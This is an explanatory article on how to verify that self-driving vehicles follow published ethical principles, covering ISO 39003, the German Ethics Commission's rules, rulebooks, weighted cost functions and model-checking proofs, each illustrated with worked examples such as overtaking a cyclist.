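# Verifying that self-driving vehicles behave according to stated ethical principles

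## What is being verified, and against which principles

In a self-driving vehicle, software controls the steering, braking and acceleration, and nobody on board has to watch the road for some or all of the journey. Governments, standards bodies and manufacturers have published ethical principles for such vehicles. Under most of these principles, the vehicles should do less harm than human drivers do and treat the people around them fairly. Verifying compliance means producing evidence that vehicles in traffic behave according to the principles. This is difficult because the principles are often loosely worded, and because "behave" may refer to a program, to the movements of a car, or to how a cyclist beside the car interprets those movements.

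### The vehicle and its limits

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Engineers usually grade automation on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the scale, reserves the term ADS for levels 3 to 5. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system can drive without anyone standing by, but only within set conditions.

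Those conditions, called its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and times of day engineers designed it for. The robotaxis that now carry paying passengers are level 4 vehicles, and a robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of a single city, except during snow or flooding.

The domain matters to ethics as well as to engineering. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) listed limiting the domain to traffic environments that the system can control as one way to keep a vehicle out of situations in which it must harm somebody. The domain also complicates any claim that a vehicle is safer than human drivers. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the report of a European Commission expert group, warns against comparing the record of an ADS that drives only in good weather with that of humans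 who also drive in bad weather.

### From values to perception

*Road traffic safety (RTS)* (ISO 39003, 2023), an international standard, distinguishes "driving behaviour", which people designed and programmed into the vehicle, from "conduct", which is what results from that behaviour in the real world. It also treats other road users' perception of the conduct as a separate stage. Adding the steps before design gives a chain that runs from values to stated principles, testable requirements, designed behaviour, conduct, and perception.

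An invented example illustrates the chain. A manufacturer holds the value that all people are of equal worth. It publishes the principle that its cars will protect cyclists as well as they protect passengers. Its engineers turn this into a numerical requirement, such as a gap of at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist, and build software that rejects any path with a smaller gap. On the road, one of the cars passes a cyclist at a certain distance, and the cyclist either feels safe or doesn't.

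Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are right. The principle may leave out part of the value, since a promise about cyclists does not cover somebody in a wheelchair. The requirement may fail to serve the principle's purpose, because a gap of 1.5 metres could be ample at 30 km/h and frightening at 90 km/h. Software that learned from recordings of human drivers may reproduce the 1.2 metres that those drivers left. Even if the software is faultless, the camera may place the cyclist 40 centimetres too far towards the kerb, so that the planner calculates a 1.5 metre gap from the wrong position and the car passes at 1.1 metres. Finally, a car may leave plenty of room but still alarm the cyclist by following silently for ten seconds before it passes.

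That last failure is more than a public relations problem, because it breaches at least one published principle. ISO writes that a vehicle should not take another road user's space, "or even be perceived, in its actual conduct, as doing so". Measuring the gap alone could not show compliance with that principle.

### Kinds of checking

Verifying a system is different from validating it. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue that to have confidence in a machine's ethical behaviour, people have to specify what it should do in particular circumstances, verify that it does so, and validate that the specification is what its users want. Suppose the specification is that a car must leave a 1.5-metre gap when overtaking a cyclist. Engineers verify it by running the software through thousands of simulated overtakes and measuring the smallest gap. They validate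 it by studying real cyclists to find out whether 1.5 metres is enough; in a crosswind, riders might need two. On a road, the people with most at stake are often not users of the vehicle, so validation has to consider a wider group of people than it would for a household robot.

Quality assurance covers the organisation as well as the product. A quality engineer might check whether a second person reviewed every change to the overtaking code, or whether the staff who labelled images of cyclists were trained for it. An audit is an examination by somebody outside the development team. For example, an inspector might pick twenty of the recorded overtaking tests and have the company rerun them. A safety case is a written argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as passing cyclists in one city by day. The argument rests on supporting claims (the sensors find cyclists in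 time, the planner keeps the gap, the car drops back if the planner can't), each backed by test results. A critic can challenge any of these claims, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects them.

### The published principles

The German Ethics Commission, whose fourteen members included a former constitutional judge as chair, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen, set out twenty rules for automated driving. Under these rules, a government may license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Where danger is unavoidable, the software must be programmed to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. It must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and Germany has since written this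 ban into its road traffic law.

The same rule is hard to test because it prohibits offsetting victims against one another but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". A car that turns away from five people and towards one has reduced the number of injuries, but it also appears to have offset victims. The Commission held that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question, which leaves the tester with no correct answer to compare the car's output with.

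Bonnefon and colleagues made 20 recommendations, which cover privacy, explanation and liability as well as crashes. On safety they ask for more than the Germans did. Overall harm must not exceed a benchmark based on conventional driving, and no category of road user (pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, vehicle passengers) may face greater risk than that benchmark. Less congestion or cleaner air cannot make up for more injuries. They also suggest that regulators might require cars to "behave differently around some categories of road users". If cyclists suffer more than their share of harm for the time they spend on the road, cars should slow down near them and leave them more space, provided total harm to other groups does not increase.

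Bonnefon and colleagues include young children and wheelchair users among their examples. Giving these people extra space need not conflict with the German ban on distinguishing people by age or constitution, because the ban applies once an accident has become unavoidable, whereas the extra space belongs to ordinary driving. Bonnefon and colleagues also insist that such programming would correct an existing inequality and would not place a higher value on a cyclist's safety. Still, the same software must meet both demands. A car has to recognise children to take more care around them, but under the German rule it must not use that recognition when every available path leads to a collision. A tester therefore cannot judge compliance just by finding a child detector in the code.

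A clean record of obeying traffic law does not establish that a vehicle behaves ethically. Bonnefon and colleagues see traffic rules as a means to safety, and think it may be right for a car to break one, for instance by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through, but not for the sake of comfort or efficiency. A log of violations is therefore hard to assess ethically unless it also records the reason for each.

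The third text, ISO 39003, has eleven principles, several of which ISO took from medical ethics. Seven ranked values stand above them. Human dignity comes first, and "security and safety" comes fifth, below freedom of mobility and social progress. This order is strange for a standard whose stated purpose is to make road traffic safer. A manufacturer who took the ranking literally could defend trading some safety for mobility, which both the German and the European group rule out. Anyone who calls a vehicle "ethical" therefore has to specify which text's principles they mean.

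There are other lists of principles. The Czech Ministry of Transport set up its own ethics committee in March 2020, and the British government has drafted safety principles.

### How much one would have to see

Some commitments are visible in a single manoeuvre, others only in the records of many vehicles. Some apply to the company rather than the car.

| Commitment | Source | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
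| Slow down a little at an unsignalled crossing, even an empty one | ISO | One manoeuvre |
| Do not cut into somebody else's place in a queue | ISO | One manoeuvre |
| Reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency | Ethics Commission | One manoeuvre |
| Cause less harm than human driving | Ethics Commission | Fleet |
| Put no category of road user at greater risk | Bonnefon and colleagues | Fleet |
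| Make no distinction by age, gender or constitution in an unavoidable accident | Ethics Commission | Fleet, or the design itself |
| Keep observing and improving systems already delivered | Ethics Commission | Organisation |
| Explain what happened and one's own part in it | Bonnefon and colleagues | Organisation |

A manoeuvre can be easy to observe but hard to judge. ISO asks vehicles to support the flow of traffic even at the expense of their own progress. It also holds that passengers' needs count, so it objects to leaving a car at the mouth of a side road for 20 minutes because the wait suits the network as a whole. An observer who watches the car wait for three minutes cannot tell whether the wait shows consideration for other traffic or neglect of the passengers. Existing benchmarks offer little help, because they cover events such as a sudden cut-in or a braking car ahead. *Principles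 and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) calls such events ethically straightforward because every party gains from a good response, and points out that everyday driving also contains situations in which the parties' interests conflict.

Commitments about a fleet's behavior are hard to verify because data are scarce. Bonnefon and colleagues apply their safety test to each new model or update separately, so a good average across all of a company's cars does not satisfy it. They concede that conclusive statistics on deaths and injuries may take decades, because such events are rare, automated vehicles are few and many crashes go unregistered. A company that changes its software several times a year will never accumulate decades of driving on one version. Crash counts therefore cannot verify strict compliance with the recommendation, which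 is presumably why the group also wants data on near-collisions, sudden braking and the recognition of traffic lights.

The ban on personal distinctions is the principle for which it is hardest to decide what to check. A single crash in which a car hit an older person and missed a younger one doesn't show whether the software complied. A pattern across many crashes would be better evidence, but crashes that leave the software a real choice between people are rare. Inspecting the design to establish that age plays no part in the calculation seems more practical, but this is harder with software that learns from data, which might respond to height or gait even if nobody gave it an age category.

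### ISO 39003 in more detail

ISO 39003 comes closest to a procedure. Dorn, a Cranfield University researcher whom the drafting committee invited to join, reports in *Case Study 3* that the committee worked through nine versions between October 2019 and January 2022. The published text applies only to level 5 vehicles. ISO defines an automated driving system as one that meets the requirements for level 5, whereas SAE's definition starts at level 3. Today's robotaxis therefore fall outside the standard, though their makers are free to borrow from it.

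The ISO document's central device is the "driving action policy", an "algorithmic statement that is evaluated TRUE before an action is taken". The planner, the part of the software that proposes manoeuvres, may carry one out only if the statement is true. Designers derive these statements from maxims, which are Kantian general rules that each name an action, the conditions for it and its purpose. One of ISO's examples is to get in front of another car in a queue in order to arrive sooner, when this is safe on the assumption that the other driver will be frightened and yield. A designer puts each maxim through eight checks, including whether it contradicts itself, whether it exploits the predictable good conduct of others, and whether the driver would still accept it after changing places with the other car. Further checks compare it with the other maxims and with the values and principles.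 The queue-jumping maxim plainly fails the check on exploiting others, and a designer might respond with a policy that allows a merge only if the gap is not part of a queue.

A car with that policy can still jump the queue, because the software evaluates the statement on its own picture of the scene. If it misclassifies four waiting cars as parked, the space ahead of them looks free and the policy returns TRUE. The designed behaviour satisfies the principle even though the car's actual conduct violates it. ISO declares actual conduct to be "beyond the scope of this document", although several of its principles, including the one about queues, concern only conduct.

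The standard's section on assessment starts with the organisation and ends with the product. Assessors first ask whether anyone on the company's board champions ethics, whether project budgets leave room for it and what the company demands of its suppliers. In the development organisation, they look at training, staff diversity and whether engineers have a way to raise objections. They then examine specific processes, such as how much discretion individual programmers have over ethical choices and how ethics specialists review changes to vehicles already in service. The final stage is checking after implementation, which ISO wants done before commercial delivery and public use. Even at this stage, assessors mainly examine the company's own checks, and ISO's list does not require them to ride in the vehicle. They ask how complete the checks were, how independent they were of project management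 and how failures were handled.

ISO describes the standard as a set of guidelines that decision makers "could choose to self-certify against". It sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions, and a company may replace the suggested values and principles with its own. An in-house team may do the assessment, though ISO recommends that it explain how independent it is. The assessment has no pass mark, and reports should be clear about weaknesses, though the recommended overall tone is "one of encouragement". Dorn describes a formal declaration as a way to assure buyers and society that the vehicle's design "has considered and addressed" the ethical issues in the standard, which a company could truthfully declare even if the car cuts into queues.

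ISO's list of considerations for assessors includes whether they can trace each ethical requirement through to implementation and verification. For an outsider, this is probably the most valuable item on the list. To make such tracing possible, a company would first have to write its principles down as requirements exact enough to trace.

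## Writing an ethical principle as a rule that can be tested

A tester can't measure whether a vehicle follows a principle such as "put safety first" until someone chooses a quantity to stand for safety, such as the probability of an injury or the speed at impact, and decides how much of it is tolerable. Someone also has to decide which takes priority when safety conflicts with traffic law or with the passengers' wish to arrive. Traffic law leaves similar gaps. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for US state traffic laws, requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that developers have to turn this phrase into a number. One developer might choose two seconds, which is 28 metres at 50 km/h, and another might choose one second.

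How a violation is measured affects what the car does, even when the rule looks simple. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the software scores a journey 1 when the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, the score gives no incentive to slow down after the first violation. Counting the seconds spent above the limit rewards getting back under it quickly, and multiplying those seconds by the excess speed also rewards keeping the excess small. All three measures give zero to a journey within the limit, and they differ only in how they score a journey that exceeds it.

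### Costs and constraints

A car's planner compares possible trajectories over roughly the next ten seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. A simple cost for following a lane smoothly is

J = C₁ Σ e² + C₂ Σ (Δδ)²

where e is the car's distance from its intended path at each moment, Δδ is the change in steering angle since the moment before, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path. Engineers can add ethical terms in the same way, for instance a charge for passing close to a pedestrian. The method resembles consequentialism, the family of ethical theories that judge an action by its results, because a large enough gain on one term can outweigh a loss on any other.

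A constraint excludes trajectories altogether, much as ISO's driving action policies do. If d is the gap to a cyclist, the constraint d ≥ 1.5 m removes every trajectory with a smaller gap, however much time it would save. Constraints are closer to deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences.

Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every constraint, but the car still has to do something. Engineers therefore often soften a constraint by allowing a shortfall s, so that d ≥ 1.5 − s, and adding a large penalty M × s. If M is high enough, the shortfall stays at zero as long as an acceptable path exists. When none exists, the relative sizes of the Ms determine which rule the car breaks, so a rule that looked absolute is actually weighed against the others.

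Suppose a car's lane is blocked on a two-lane road. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and becomes another obstacle. If the centre line is a soft constraint, the car can cross it to go round when the oncoming lane is empty. If using the shoulder carries a lower penalty than crossing the centre line, the car takes the shoulder. An inspector who reads only the list of rules, without the penalty weights, can't predict which of these the car will do.

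D'Amato and colleagues propose a fixed hierarchy of constraints. They surround the car with a "duty of care envelope", the minimum acceptable distance to another road user in the current conditions, which contains a smaller collision envelope. The planner must not plan a path that brings anybody into the duty of care envelope. It must also obey explicit traffic rules, but may break one to avoid or lessen an imminent collision if no lawful manoeuvre would achieve this, obeying would cause greater harm, and the breach does not violate the duty owed to somebody else.

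D'Amato and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car on a road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the line. If another vehicle is approaching, the car has to brake in its own lane even if it then hits the pedestrian, because it may not resolve one conflict by creating another. They concede that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome.

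If the rule is that a car may break traffic law only when a collision is imminent, a tester can find each breach in the car's log and check whether it met that condition. But the log will contain the planner's own prediction of the collision, so if the planner predicts too many collisions, too many breaches would pass the test.

### Rulebooks

A planner with dozens of constraints needs a priority order among them. Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, devised the rulebook to specify that order. Each rule is a function r that gives any outcome x a violation score, with r(x) = 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of the car and of everybody in the scene. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score, so that braking lowers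 the score even when the car cannot avoid a crash.

The rulebook then ranks the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

An outcome may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. Under a complete ranking, no amount of saved time can make up for even a slightly worse score on a rule ranked above punctuality.

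The team tested different rankings on the planner of a Renault Zoe that had to pass a stationary vehicle. With clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With the order reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close. A rulebook may also leave the two rules unranked, which permits both paths. Censi and colleagues count this as a strength because a regulator can set the rankings that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. But if the ethical principle being tested is about the unranked pair, a car could violate the principle and still pass the test.

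Another of their experiments involved an unavoidable crash. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when, according to the planner's data, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. The car could not brake hard enough to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The team then gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. With this change, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way, at a higher impact speed. Either rulebook could be described as "avoiding collisions comes first", but the second accepts a harder impact to avoid a collision that would be the car's fault.

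nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and considered every other priority open to discussion. In their view, the priorities that concern safety and liability belong in national or global regulation, after public debate, and engineers should not be the ones to choose them.

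These rulebooks score an outcome once it is known, whereas a planner has to act before it knows what the people around it will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, therefore gives each rule a measure of risk ρ and a tolerance γ. The score of a planned trajectory τ becomes

r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(τ) − γ, 0).

The measure might be the average violation, the worst case, or the level that the car will stay below 99.9% of the time. Every trajectory within the tolerance scores zero and counts as equally safe, so the planner chooses between them using the lower-ranked rules. Without a tolerance, the planner would keep accepting worse results on every other rule for tiny reductions in the top risk.

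Wongpiromsarn's example shows how much these settings matter. A car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. It can carry on, slow down gently, brake hard to a stop, or move one metre sideways. Carrying on has a 0.1% chance of a collision. Slowing gently has a 1% chance, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross, but the impact would be less severe. The other two options avoid a collision. The ranking stays the same throughout, with avoiding collisions first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort.

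Each of the four manoeuvres is best under some setting. If the rule allows a 0.1% chance of collision, the car carries on. If the limit is stricter, the car brakes, or moves sideways if the rule also allows it to deviate a metre from its lane. If the rule instead limits the worst possible severity to a level between those of the two collisions, the car slows gently. A published ranking that puts "avoid hitting pedestrians" first is therefore compatible with all four manoeuvres.

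### Ethical goal functions

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, doubt that any list of rules will be enough. They look at speeding and mounting the kerb, two offences that a careful driver might sometimes commit, and draw on a Law Commission of England and Wales consultation that received 178 responses.

Some respondents would never let an automated car speed. They argued that any tolerance would become the real limit, and that a car should not begin a manoeuvre that requires speeding. Others would allow speeding to finish an overtake when there is oncoming traffic, or to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops. One proposal capped the time above the limit at 5 or 10 seconds.

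Most respondents accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, and about a third to keep traffic moving. British law excuses a driver who leaves the road to save a life, but a programmer would have to specify which emergencies qualify. The car would also need to detect whether the pavement is clear and predict whether somebody sitting outside a café would find its approach threatening. Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody can write out every set of circumstances in advance.

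They don't think learning from examples closes the gap. Crashes are rare, so no collection of recorded driving will contain all the cases that matter. Even with enough examples, a car would learn what drivers did without learning why, and would have no principle to apply to a new situation. It also couldn't justify its decision to a court. They accept that learning works well for recognising objects and keeping to a lane.

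Their solution is an ethical goal function, a mathematical statement of how good or bad each outcome or action is, which people write and the car then maximises. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, develop the idea. They would leave perception to neural networks and put the goal function in a separate layer of explicit reasoning that supervises them, where people can read and change it. The simplest form comes from Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*:

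U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world, each Aᵢ is an attribute of that state (such as physical harm or legality), uᵢ converts the attribute into a value, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The formula has the same form as a planner's cost function but differs in which attributes it contains and who sets the weights. A survey in the same paper suggests that the weights may need to vary between emergencies and ordinary driving.

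The choice of attributes follows augmented utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism scores only outcomes, while this framework also scores the agent, the action and the "experiencer", meaning the people from whose point of view society judges the event. It covers the whole event as it unfolds. If two overtakes both end without contact, a function of this kind could still give one a lower score because the car crossed a solid line or frightened the cyclist for ten seconds beforehand.

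The framework does not specify how much weight to give fright relative to delay. Gros and colleagues would start with a list of attributes based on moral psychology and medical ethics. They would ask a broad sample of people to rank these attributes in high-risk and low-risk scenes and add any that are missing. Regulators would then check the result against the law.

Reed and colleagues want an international body to set the framework and national ministers to be accountable for the values. Manufacturers could still tune comfort or sportiness within those limits. Reed and colleagues reject letting passengers choose with a dial that runs from altruistic to egoistic, because an egoistic setting could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. They also lean towards applying the function all the time, because reserving it for emergencies would require a definition of "emergency", which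 would bring back the difficulty with rules.

This case against explicit rules is only partly convincing. A goal function does avoid the need for a separate clause for each situation. However, the consultation shows that people disagree about when a car may speed, and the function has to get its weights from the same divided public. Reed and colleagues do not write out a goal function, and they observe that ethicists, lawyers and legislators had not supplied one either. They also expect a manufacturer to use the function after a crash to show that its car acted ethically, but the manufacturer could show at most that the car maximised the function. Validation would still have to establish whether the function captures what people meant by the principle.

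### Whether such a function can be learned

Reed and colleagues overstate the technical limits when they say that a goal function "cannot be 'learned' by the automated system" and that humans must construct it. Censi and colleagues had already written in 2019 that engineers could learn some rules, and some of the priorities between them, from data. They gave the minimum clearance from an obstacle as a good candidate, because a learned value would suit the local driving culture. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, lets the order of whole groups of rules change with the driving context and proposes a method for fitting that order to data.

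The objection that a trained system cannot explain itself is also weaker than it was, because a language model can discuss a traffic dilemma in plain words and give reasons for preferring one manoeuvre. However, those reasons may not describe the computation that steered the vehicle, so a fluent justification is poor evidence that the vehicle complied with the principle.

A function can come from data and still be testable, provided that someone with the authority to do so has examined and adopted it. Data on how people drive, or on which manoeuvres they prefer, can reveal the trade-offs they make, including bad ones. A system that learns from drivers who pass cyclists too closely will do the same, and more data of the same kind will not reveal the error. Censi and colleagues guard against this by keeping hand-written safety rules at the top of the ranking and allowing learning only at the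 levels below. Gros and colleagues would also learn from data, by deriving attributes from people's answers, but the participants know that they are making an ethical judgement and a regulator reviews the result.

### A cyclist and a solid line

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road where the law forbids crossing the solid centre line. The car can stay behind (A), squeeze past at the minimum legal clearance (B), or cross the line and leave a wide gap (C). The score in the last column adds 10 points for each 1-in-10-million risk of injury, 20 for each breach of a traffic rule and 1 for each second of delay. A lower score is better. All the numbers are illustrative.

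| Option | Injuries per 10 million encounters | Rule breaches | Delay | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | 0.5 | 0 | 40 s | 5 + 0 + 40 = 45 |
| B: squeeze past | 10 | 0 | 0 s | 100 + 0 + 0 = 100 |
| C: cross the line | 1 | 1 | 0 s | 10 + 20 + 0 = 30 |

A car whose rulebook ranks safety strictly above everything else chooses A, which has the lowest risk, while a car that uses the weighted sum chooses C. The first car's maker can say that it never trades safety for anything, and the second's can say that safety carries by far the heaviest weight, since one expected injury counts for as much as 100 million seconds of delay, or about three years. Both makers can claim to put safety first, so checking the cars against that phrase would pass either one.

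B can also win if the rulebook ignores differences in risk below a set tolerance, as Wongpiromsarn's does, and ranks safety above traffic law and traffic law above delay. With a tolerance of 1 in 10 million, A and C tie on safety, and A wins because it breaks no traffic law. With a tolerance of 10 in 10 million, all three options tie on safety. B then wins because C breaks a traffic law and A causes more delay. The car squeezes past the cyclist at twenty times the risk of waiting, even though safety still ranks first.

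Under the weighted sum, the car's choice depends on the points assigned to injury risk. The car picks B below about 2.2 points per 1-in-10-million risk, C between there and 40, and A above 40. A high enough weight therefore gives the same result as strict priority, but the weight needed depends on the situation. If the wait behind the cyclist were 400 seconds instead of 40, the weight would have to exceed 760 for the car to stay behind.

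In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics found the same difficulty in a more realistic setting. They used recorded driving to calculate weights that would make a weighted sum reproduce the choices of a strict ranking, and tested them in simulation with 25 rules. Engineers commonly space the weights far apart, for example 100 for safety, 10 for law and 1 for comfort. The team could calculate weights for eleven types of scene, and in nine of them the suitable weights were nearly equal. The usual spacing failed because it made the comfort weight too small relative to the reward for progress. No set of weights stayed valid throughout a simulated drive, and half of the sets failed by the next sampled moment.

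The form of the penalty also matters. If the planner squares each violation, a shortfall of 10 centimetres in a required gap adds a penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and smaller shortfalls add almost nothing. Hajieghrary and colleagues proved that when breaking a rule would let the car do better on a lower-ranked goal, no finite weight on a squared penalty reproduces the strict ranking exactly, and the chosen plan always violates the rule slightly. An auditor who finds a weight of 100 beside "safety" in the code therefore hasn't established that safety has priority.

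The rules of D'Amato and colleagues would give another result. They exclude C, because no collision is imminent and the ban on crossing the line is explicit. They may also exclude B, depending on how wide the duty of care envelope is. If a developer set it at the minimum legal clearance, the car could pass the cyclist at a risk of 10 in 10 million but could not cross the line into an empty lane to pass at a risk of 1 in 10 million. A regulator could fail any of these cars only if it had set the measure of risk, the tolerance and the ranking or weights before the test.

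## Proofs and assurance arguments made during development

Once the measures, tolerances and priorities are set, developers can check the vehicle against them before it drives anywhere. They can try to prove mathematically that its software obeys the priorities, and they can write a structured argument that the whole vehicle, together with the company behind it, keeps to the principle.

### How model checking works

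Formal verification uses logic to prove that a system meets its specification. Most of the proofs described here use model checking. An engineer builds a model of the vehicle's decision-making system and writes the required property as a logical formula. A program then checks every state the model can reach to see whether any violates the formula.

Suppose a car is waiting behind a cyclist. A very small model might record only whether the car is following or overtaking, and whether the oncoming lane is clear or occupied, which makes four states. The car may start to overtake when the lane is clear, and the lane can change at any moment. The property is

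□(overtaking → clear)

where □ means "always" and → means "implies". The checker starts from "following, occupied" and tries every permitted step. It soon finds a sequence in which the lane clears, the car pulls out and a van turns into the lane, so that the car is overtaking in an occupied lane. The checker reports this sequence as a counterexample. The car does not control the van, so no software could satisfy the property. The engineer has to replace it, perhaps with a promise that the car never starts to overtake unless the lane is clear and pulls back in if that changes.

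A hand-built model may differ from the software installed in the vehicle. Some checkers avoid this problem by exploring the possible executions of the program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes one, Agent Java PathFinder, which examines the code that will run in operation. The engineer still has to model the program's surroundings.

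### An aircraft that picks the least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this checker to a program that makes the high-level decisions of an unmanned aircraft. The program is a "belief-desire-intention" agent, which stores its information about the world, its goals and its chosen actions. Its programmers supply its normal plans. If these run out or fail, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical principles it might violate. The agent ranks the principles by how serious it would be to violate them and picks the plan with the least serious violations.

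In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three alternatives:

- turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule
- make an emergency landing, which breaks a minimum-height rule and risks hitting both objects on the ground and other aircraft
- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft

The agent turns left and, when the intruder matches the turn, heads back to base.

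The team proved four properties of this scenario, one for each principle. The property for the gravest principle, φ₄ (do not collide with aircraft), is

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

where B means "the agent believes". In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan risks a collision with an aircraft, it also believes that every other plan it has not yet tried carries that risk. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and explored every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. This took 54 states and between 21 and 25 seconds per property.

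The B in each formula limits what the proof covers. A later article by the team, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), describes the agent as choosing the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs include the planner's labels, which the team wrote into the program by hand for each scenario instead of building a general planner. They also assumed that the designer knew every context in advance, and they recorded only whether a plan violated a principle, not how badly. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), they assumed that the agent's behaviour in normal circumstances was ethical by default. For a car, that assumption would leave out most of what the published principles cover, such as how much room the car gives a cyclist in ordinary driving.

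As with ISO's driving action policies, a perception error can lead the agent to choose a harmful action without breaking any of its rules. If a car's camera missed a pedestrian on the verge, the planner would label a swerve onto the verge as harmless and the agent would choose it, yet every proved property would still hold. Fisher wrote in slides for a 2015 workshop that verifying the agent shows "not what system does, but what it tries to do". Charisi and colleagues add that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the true-or-false statements that such an agent reasons with. For example, someone has to decide how close a pedestrian must be to count as "in the way", and the proof takes that decision as given.

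### Good choices with bad outcomes

Harm can occur even when every label is right. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) modelled a robot and two simulated humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The humans may wander towards the hole, and the robot can save them by blocking their path. Before each move, a "consequence engine" predicts the outcome of every available action and discards those that are worse for the humans.

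The team checked this engine against every combination of four possible outcomes for four actions, which makes 65,536 cases. They proved that it selects an action that lets a human fall only if all the other actions would too. Yet on the grid, one of the two humans fell into the hole 71.9% of the time. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. By the time the second human was in danger, the hole lay between that human and the robot. The engine predicted the results of only one action at a time, so it could not detect that a harmless first move would leave it unable to prevent the later fall.

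A similar proof would hold for a car that drives past a line of parked vehicles at 50 km/h and brakes as hard as it can when a child runs out, because braking is then the best choice left. The German Ethics Commission demands that vehicles stay out of such situations, which depends on the car's speed several seconds earlier. To cover that demand, the property being proved would have to apply to whole sequences of decisions.

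### Proving that the rules are the right ones

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, apply the distinction between verification and validation to ethical rules. They validate a set of rules by checking that it gives acceptable results in particular scenarios, and they show why this is needed with the example of a smart home that refused to evacuate its residents from a fire.

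Dennis and Fisher's team had programmed the home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which a bad effect may accompany a good one but may not be the means to it. Keeping residents safe scored +10, and having the lights on scored −1 because it uses electricity. In an evacuation at night, residents needed the lights on to find their way out, which made a bad effect the means to a good one. The program applied its rules correctly and ruled the evacuation out. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the specification without noticing the problem, and their team could not at first agree on how to fix it.

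If crossing a solid line counts as slightly bad, the doctrine of double effect would forbid a car from crossing one to give a cyclist more room, because the bad act would be the means to the benefit. Checking that the car always gives a cyclist enough room when the oncoming lane is empty would reveal this problem, but proving that the software implements double effect would not.

The scenario checks must come from a source other than the program. In the text of the aircraft paper, a collision with a manned aircraft is the gravest violation in a brake-failure scenario, but the printed code numbers the ranks in reverse, presumably by mistake. An agent using the printed ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. A property written from the text would expose the error, whereas one generated from the code's ranking would wrongly confirm that the agent was behaving ethically.

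### Traffic law as logic

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) later applied similar methods to the rules of the road in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 logical rules for an adviser. The car sends the adviser its beliefs and intentions, and the adviser returns actions marked "must" or "should". For example, if the car reports seriously reduced visibility, it must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights.

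An inspector can compare each coded rule with the printed one, which is harder to do with a planner's penalty weights. But the adviser does not check whether its recommendations conflict. The car also still makes the final decision, so somebody has to test separately whether it follows the advice. Collenette and colleagues assume that the car reports its situation truthfully, though they note that this assumption is not always safe, since Volkswagen sold cars that changed their behaviour during emissions tests.

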